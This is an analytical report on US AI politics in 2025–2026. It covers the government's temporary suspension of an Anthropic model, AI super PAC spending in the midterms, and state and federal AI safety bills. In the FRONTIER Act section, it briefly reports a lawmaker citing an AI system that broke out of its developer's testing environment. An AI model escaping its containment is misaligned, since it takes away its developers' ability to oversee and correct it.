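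On June 12, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

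The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the flaw could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests and had a strong incentive to minimize the problem. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration also made it easier to suspect that the Pentagon dispute had played a part.

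The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries but applied it to nearly all foreigners everywhere. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology is an export only if the company "releases" the technology, and someone who only prompts a model never sees its weights or source code. Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities from its replies through distillation, but the regulations do not treat ordinary software as released just because a skilled person could reverse-engineer it. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which implies that many members thought existing law did not cover such access. A legal technology company sued on June 23, but the government lifted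 the order a week later, before a court had settled the question.

On June 26 Commerce let selected US organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had built a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. Anthropic also promised the government earlier pre-release access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious flaws, and computing power for joint research.

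Those promises resemble the duties that safety regulation would impose, and the government obtained them without a new law. However, they bind only Anthropic, which describes the industry standard it hopes will follow as voluntary. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) reports that President Trump had created a voluntary program for pre-release testing of models only ten days before the letter. The suspension gave other developers a strong reason to take part in the program. OpenAI soon limited the release of GPT-5.6, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, and Axios reported that the government had delayed one of OpenAI's models.

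### Alliances that change with the issue

Companies line up differently on each export question. Microsoft and Google, like Nvidia, disliked the diffusion rule's caps, while Anthropic defended the rule and OpenAI wanted to keep its structure. Microsoft and Amazon then sided with Anthropic against Nvidia on the GAIN AI Act. After the June suspension, Amazon, whose researchers had found the flaw, began drafting with Anthropic, Microsoft and Google a common scale for rating such flaws. Each company's position follows from what it sells or buys, so alliances on export policy are short-lived, and no standing coalition has formed like the one that defends fair use.

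The results also offer little evidence that the lobbying spending reported in filings decides export policy. Anthropic outspent Nvidia in the first half of 2026, yet for most of the previous year and a half it lost. The administration dropped the diffusion rule and approved the H20 and then the H200, and Congress abandoned the GAIN AI Act. Huang's direct access to Trump, which lobbying reports don't record, is a more plausible reason for those outcomes than Nvidia's lobbying budget. Nvidia's position weakened in November, when the Megaspeed reports gave members of both parties a reason to act on bills that had been pending since at least July. Congress may now give Anthropic much of what it asked for on chips, mainly in response to the Nvidia scandal.

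## Election spending in 2026

AI companies lobby legislators in office, and AI investors and executives also tried to influence who would be elected in 2026. Their super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in that year's elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). At their early 2026 pace, Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI together would spend about as much on all federal lobbying in a year.

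Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Starting in January, they will choose the committee chairs who decide which AI bills get a markup.

### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national set of rules that would override state AI laws. Public First, which started months later, supports stronger safeguards. Each network has a lead super PAC, one arm for each party, and a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

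| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First PAC |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million to the lead super PAC |

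Very few donors funded Leading the Future. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, lists only four contributions for the last months of 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. For the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future (2026) reported a single contribution, another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz. Neither filing lists OpenAI as a donor. Brockman's gift suggests that at least part of the company's leadership shares the network's aims, but it does not prove that the company directed the money.

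In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, and many news outlets assumed the money would pay for campaign advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported in April that Anthropic had ruled that out. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, Public First had benefited from looking better funded for the election than it was. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and stated that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election.

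The restriction does not fully separate Anthropic's money from the campaign. A nonprofit of this kind must generally keep political activity below half of its spending, so each restricted dollar that Public First Action spends on public education lets it spend more of other donors' money on elections. It sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and the public cannot see who donated that money. Anthropic's executives and employees also supplied much of the $3.4 million that Public First PAC raised in that quarter. Amodei's $1 million, like Brockman's donation, was a personal gift.

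Public First Action claimed a much larger total. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that by June 30 the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Nobody outside the group can check that figure.

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. The group counts Anthropic among the donors, so the total does not measure what the industry could spend on candidates.

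### The $125 million and the $50.8 million

In January 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million, according to NOTUS (2026). The super PACs' own filings show only $50.8 million in receipts and $49.6 million in remaining cash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

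The lower figure can be reconstructed by adding up the contributions from outside the network. Leading the Future received four contributions totaling $50.1 million. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Lonsdale Enterprises, the firm of Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, gave $250,000 to American Mission. Leading the Future also sent $5 million to each of those two committees, but this isn't counted because it was already in the network.

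That leaves about $74 million. Some of it may have gone to nonprofits such as Build American AI, which the announcement covered but the filings do not. But the announced figures are hard to explain by nonprofit spending alone. If the network raised $125 million and had $70 million left on December 31, it had spent $55 million. The super PACs had spent only about $1.5 million, so the nonprofits would have had to spend more than $50 million in under five months.

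The $125 million more likely included pledges that donors had not yet paid. Andreessen Horowitz gave its second $25 million in February, but the network's announced total had risen only to "more than $140 million" by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). If the whole gift had been new, the total should have reached $150 million, so at least part of it was probably already included in the earlier figure.

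Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page on Molly White's tracker of technology money in politics, lists $80.8 million raised over the whole election cycle, but the donors it names gave about $76 million. The difference is close to the $5 million that Leading the Future first sent to Think Big, which the tracker probably counted twice. The network spent $37.6 million supporting or opposing candidates.

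### The model from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want stricter rules, and giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

Most candidates who receive money under this model would win without it. The donations are small by the network's standards and earn it goodwill and a high success rate. Its attacks are rare and expensive because they are meant to influence every other legislator. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who had been critical of crypto, and took credit when he lost. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career".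 A legislator who believes that may drop a bill even if Fairshake spends nothing in their race.

Leading the Future followed the plan closely. It spent money in 50 races but directed virtually all of its opposition spending, $8.2 million, against one person, the New York legislator Alex Bores. It spent nothing against Republicans. Many of the candidates it supported were running in safe seats. They included the New York Democrats Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle, who each got about $1 million in support.

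A safe seat can still have a competitive primary, though. The network planned to spend $1.5 million on three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, according to Fox News. Their districts reliably vote Republican, but all three faced primary challengers, so the money might have mattered in the primaries.

### What the advertisements were about

Before the March primary in Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House. Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". It did not mention artificial intelligence, and the closest reference was a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober, who has worked as a lawyer for Elon Musk, won the nomination.

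Leading the Future had good reason to leave AI out of its advertisement. Its donors wanted a representative who would support national AI rules, and Gober would know who had paid for the advertisement even if it didn't mention AI. It only had to persuade Republican primary voters in Texas, who wanted a loyal conservative.

Other groups did talk about AI. Public First Action ran an ad in New Jersey that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". A nonprofit can run such an ad without counting it as election advertising if it avoids phrases such as "vote for". In Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI directly and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

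### The Bores primary

Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and ran in the June Democratic primary for a safe House seat in New York City. Both networks treated the race as a test. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Estimates of the AI money spent to help him range from about $13 million, which Sledge's totals imply, to nearly $19 million from three AI-focused groups, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The estimates differ mainly because they count different groups. His supporters outspent his opponents by every estimate, but he finished a close second.

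Leading the Future could claim to have defeated its main target, Bores. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to say they elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. Bores argued that the race had moved AI from a minor issue to the forefront of politics.

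The result probably mattered less than the warning sent by the spending. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes a pre-election view that one junior member would have little effect on AI law and that the groups were really addressing other candidates. Legislators considering a safety bill now know that the industry may spend $8 million in response, but also that the other network may spend more.

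### November's results, without the crypto money

News reports often say that crypto and AI groups spent $250 million on the midterms, of which about $170 million was crypto money. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Sherrod Brown won his race to return to the Senate, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to defeat him.

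*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of the crypto and AI industries' combined spending went to competitive races, largely because of Ohio. But the AI networks mostly avoided such races in November. In an analysis published five days before the election, Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

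The next table lists only AI money, in the competitive races that White had called by November 4. The South Carolina figure is the later total from White's tracker.

| Race | AI money | Result for that side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network, $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
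| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | AI groups, $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout won the primary, lost in November |
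| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Won |

Republicans had AI money behind them in eight of these races and lost seven. Public First's record looks better than Leading the Future's, but it covers three races and fairly small sums. One of its two wins was against a Republican in a year when Republicans did badly.

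South Carolina was Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive general election. The network set up a new super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favor data centers. The super PAC began running advertisements only in mid-October and had spent $2.51 million by December 1, all of it for Graham, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, was meanwhile attacking the senator on the same issue, with advertisements about "Data Center Darline" that accused Graham of caring more about the president's data center than about the cost of living.

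### Data centers and the two readings of the election

In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

It is harder to show that this anger decided seats in Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters, and concluded that the most pro-AI members were the most likely to lose. But it does not report how many of the Republicans who won were boosters. Republicans in Congress averaged a "Lean Booster" score on data centers, so boosters would make up much of almost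 any group of defeated Republicans. To support its conclusion, Newsweek would have to compare boosters with skeptics in similarly close districts.

The ratings are more informative about the next Congress. Party predicted members' positions on only one of five AI subjects, data centers. On safety, regulation, jobs and national security, the average Republican and the average Democrat were close. The new majority will therefore be less favorable to data centers, but the change of control is much weaker evidence that it will want stricter rules for AI models.

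Each side has read the results in its own favor. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which overlooks its own losses, including the Bores race, where it spent the most. Leading the Future had said in July that it was building a "deep bench of pro-innovation champions", and it did elect many allies, most of them in safe seats. White wrote in mid-November that nobody would guess from the industries' statements that most of their money in competitive races had backed losers. In October, before the vote, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

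Neither interpretation gives much weight to the national swing. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, notes that the AI groups spent most of their money before November, and by then the swing was beyond their control. Other big donors also lost. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

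### Why win rates do not measure the effect of money

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost, and two had yet to face voters. This record does not by itself show that the spending affected the results, because a donor who picks favorites will have a high win rate even if the money changes no votes.

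Suppose a group gives $50,000 each to 18 candidates who are certain to win and $5 million each to two candidates in close races, who both lose. Its win rate is 90 percent, but it spent $10 million on the losers and only $900,000 on winners who would have won without the money.

The same problem appears in the real data. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) examined outside spending by all types of groups in the 2026 general election. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 races, or 69 percent, but only 44 percent of the dollars backed winners because donors spent the most on close races. An industry could cite either figure. The results also depend heavily on the year. Only 3 percent of the main Republican Senate super PAC's money backed winners, compared with all of its Democratic counterpart's, a gap that reflects voters' mood more than either group's skill.

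A low win rate is an equally poor measure of the spending's effect. Graham might have lost by more without the $5.2 million, or by less if the industry's support had not made the charge about data centers easier to believe. To find out, researchers would need to compare candidates who were alike except for the money, but the AI networks spent heavily in only a handful of competitive races, too few for that comparison.

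The spending could also affect policy without changing the result of any election. White argues that Fairshake's influence in Congress comes largely from legislators' fear of it, and Brown's return to the Senate gives them less reason to be afraid. Leading the Future's reputation took less damage, because Bores, the one candidate it set out to defeat, lost. The group ended the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against him.

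## AI safety bills, 2025–2026

Leading the Future's donors want a federal law that overrides state AI laws. Congress refused to pass one before the network launched in August 2025, and again that December.

### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed the Republican budget bill by one vote, 215 to 214. One provision would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing almost any law on AI models or automated decisions. The bill included no federal rules to replace those laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had.

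The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged senators to keep the moratorium. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws in March. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a June essay against it, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also proposed a federal transparency standard that could supersede state laws.

Provisions in a budget bill have to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband grants. Republicans held 53 seats, so opponents needed every Democrat and four Republicans to strike the provision.

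Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the Republicans whose support was in doubt, and her concerns had little to do with catastrophic risk. Nashville's music industry had helped persuade Tennessee to pass the ELVIS Act in 2024, which lets people sue over unauthorized AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn had also spent years on a federal children's online safety bill that had not become law, so state laws were still the main protection children had.

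On June 29 Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemption applied only if a law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have argued in court that the ELVIS Act placed such a burden, and musicians would have lost its protection if the judge agreed.

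Children's advocates and musicians' groups objected, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later, saying the provision could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" and that Congress should pass its own children's safety and privacy laws before blocking the states'. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in offering the amendment to strike the provision. Early on July 1 the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

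That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz also voted to remove the provision, presumably because its supporters had lost their majority and had nothing to gain from a recorded defeat. The outcome depended on a handful of Republican votes.

Musicians, children's groups and state governments defeated Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft over the moratorium. Its supporters had offered concessions in other fields, but the burden test made them unreliable. Anthropic got the outcome it wanted, largely because of a senator who sought it for different reasons.

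### The defense bill and the executive order

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump publicly asked Congress to put it in the annual defense bill, a harder route than the budget bill because it required Democratic votes in the Senate. In early December, House leaders gave up on including it.

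Negotiators on the same bill also dropped the GAIN AI Act, as Nvidia wanted, but the companies seeking preemption did not get it. No public record shows that anyone traded one provision for the other.

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and agencies to look for ways to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. He also directed his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. Blackburn had broken with Cruz over child safety and musicians' voices, but the listed exemptions did not include musicians' voices.

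The executive order gave the industry the president's public support and threatened states with lawsuits, but it provided little legal relief because such an order cannot void a state law. Only Congress, a federal agency acting under an existing statute, or a court can do that. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order, and Illinois has since enacted a similar law, Senate Bill 315.

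### California's Senate Bill 53

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers to test their largest models for severe risks and to be able to shut them down. It would also have let the state sue developers that failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After it was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report favored transparency and incident reporting, and Senator Scott Wiener wrote much of that advice into Senate Bill 53. The developers that opposed SB 1047 had therefore won their biggest concession before serious debate on SB 53 began.

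Developers split over Senate Bill 53:

- Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.
- OpenAI did not campaign against the bill by name. In August its policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements.
- Meta announced a California super PAC during the debate, then called the signed law a positive step.
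- Google and Amazon could leave the argument to the Chamber of Progress, which lobbied against the bill.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They dropped a requirement that large developers hire independent auditors every year from 2030, and they cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. State officials may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's, which is part of what OpenAI had asked for. Wiener kept the requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, along with protections for whistleblowers. There is no sign that anyone offered a concession on copyright, energy or privacy during the bargaining.

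### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, was stronger than California's law when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul's power to veto the bill gave her leverage over its sponsors. They agreed to rewrite it along the lines of Senate Bill 53, and she signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would pass the changes in 2026. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

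New York kept some duties that go further than California's. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

Anthropic took no official position when the bill passed, and its co-founder Jack Clark worried that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. After Hochul's changes, both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the law and repeated their preference for a federal standard. Investors behind Leading the Future continued to oppose it and spent heavily against Bores the next year. The developers won on substance, since New York gave up the only provision that could have kept a model off the market, but they had to accept a second state regulator, which federal preemption would have prevented. As in California, the developers are not known to have sought or been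 offered anything outside safety policy.

### The White House package

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an attempt to win the votes that federal preemption of state AI laws had lacked. The framework combined preemption with benefits for people who had opposed it or might oppose it.

| Subject | What the White House recommended | Whose support it could attract |
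| --- | --- | --- |
| Child safety | Age checks, parental controls and other protections for minors | Parents' groups and senators such as Blackburn |
| Energy costs | Protection for households from the cost of data centers, with faster permitting | Members whose voters face higher electricity bills |
| Creators | Federal protection against AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, with fair use left to the courts | Musicians and actors |
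| State laws | Preemption of state AI laws that impose undue burdens | Developers and investors |

The package did very little to address severe harm. It recommended no mandatory testing, audits or incident reports, and it advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator. It would also have stopped states from regulating how companies develop models, as Senate Bill 53 and the RAISE Act do. Had Congress adopted it as written, developers would probably have escaped the main state safety laws, and in return parents, electricity customers and performers would have gained protections. Those groups have good reasons to want the protections, but they would not make a dangerous model safer.

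This was the clearest proposal in 2025–2026 to offer concessions in other fields in exchange for preemption, and it failed. Blackburn declined to endorse it. Congress then addressed energy costs separately in the permitting act, so supporters of preemption can no longer offer protection from those costs as a new concession.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

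On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

Larger developers have more duties, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain an "independent verification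 organization", an outside assessor that the Commerce Department licenses and that can see unredacted records at any time.

The assessor has to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use this test to justify substantial risk, so the result would depend heavily on who estimates the benefits.

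If an assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time after a full written finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the government has to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and most other violations up to $1 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was roughly $90 million a day, so a $1 million daily penalty would be about 1 percent of its revenue.

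In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. Developers would face one heavier federal law instead of three fairly light state laws, and it would include the audits that California's legislature had removed. The summary contains nothing on copyright, energy or privacy, so the exchange involves only safety regulation.

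The bill would also protect developers from the government by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Its sponsors introduced it three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted the export controls it had used against Anthropic. A future administration could still restrict a model by claiming other grounds, as Commerce did in June.

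OpenAI has published its own blueprint for a federal law that would require evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports and outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on that blueprint, objects that these requirements depend on earlier steps that OpenAI does not spell out. The FRONTIER Act would face the same difficulty, because audits need a standard and qualified auditors. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules on both.

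The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation and that members had not agreed on what they wanted.

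Some senators sought a smaller measure that developers would welcome. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September on their effort to include the exemption in that year's defense bill. An antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety would be a concession to developers that might also reduce risk directly, although companies could misuse it to agree on prices or release dates.

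By early December, the proposed terms had become less favorable to the companies. Trahan issued a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and could let officials limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. Most of its provisions would not apply for 18 months. It is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The revised FRONTIER Act is better for supporters of state laws than the July version, but Obernolte, the Republican whose sponsorship made that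 version bipartisan, has not joined it. All three proposals lapse on January 3.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it and said the draft reflected proposals the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would require outside evaluators and override state frontier laws, but it differs most in how the government could stop a model.

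| Question | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may evaluate models? | Organizations that Commerce licenses | Organizations that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model? | The Commerce Secretary, subject to later review | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| Can officials tighten the standards later? | Yes, within limits | No, only Congress can |
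| What happens to state laws? | Overrides duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Does the same, and stops states and their courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Safety advocates attacked each of these choices (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The draft let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but in the United States the auditors of listed companies must register with a regulator that inspects their work. Anthropic's draft provided for registration but not inspections.

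Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". A judge considering a blocking order would have to weigh its harm to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. Calvin argued that this test, together with the limits on state courts, would probably make a model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that a law displacing state rules should at least let federal rules change as the technology does.

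Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, because a court would have made the government explain its reasons before the June suspension. But the draft would have given every developer the same protection, including any that took fewer precautions than Anthropic. Letting Commerce act immediately and go to court within days would have addressed much of the company's concern with less risk to the public.

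The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim credits the draft's rules on security at AI companies, models that escape their developers' control, and the automation of AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, soon said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Four days after Politico published the draft, Stanciuc (2026) reported the planned change in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. No member of Congress is publicly known to have introduced the draft. It left state child safety laws in place, so Anthropic avoided the dispute that had defeated the 2025 moratorium, but it offered no concession in copyright, energy or export policy. Anthropic had been the best-known supporter of state safety laws among developers, and after October it was harder for the company to argue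 that it wanted stricter rules than its competitors did.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes Trump comparing the page-long document to a constitution. The accord included no penalties or timeline.

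Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the main drafter of Trump's AI accord. According to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026), the idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gathered support from other guests before a White House lunch. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

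Johnson also controls which bills reach the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act had not reached it. The conversation is consistent with an effort to prevent legislation but does not prove there was one, and Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was only a start.

On December 3, the White House published dates for AI companies' safety commitments. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

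Each company will choose its own auditor and write its own standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a stricter requirement, but the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules address the same weakness. If a company misses a deadline, the government's most plausible legal remedy is the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive statements. The commission would have to show that the company had misled consumers.

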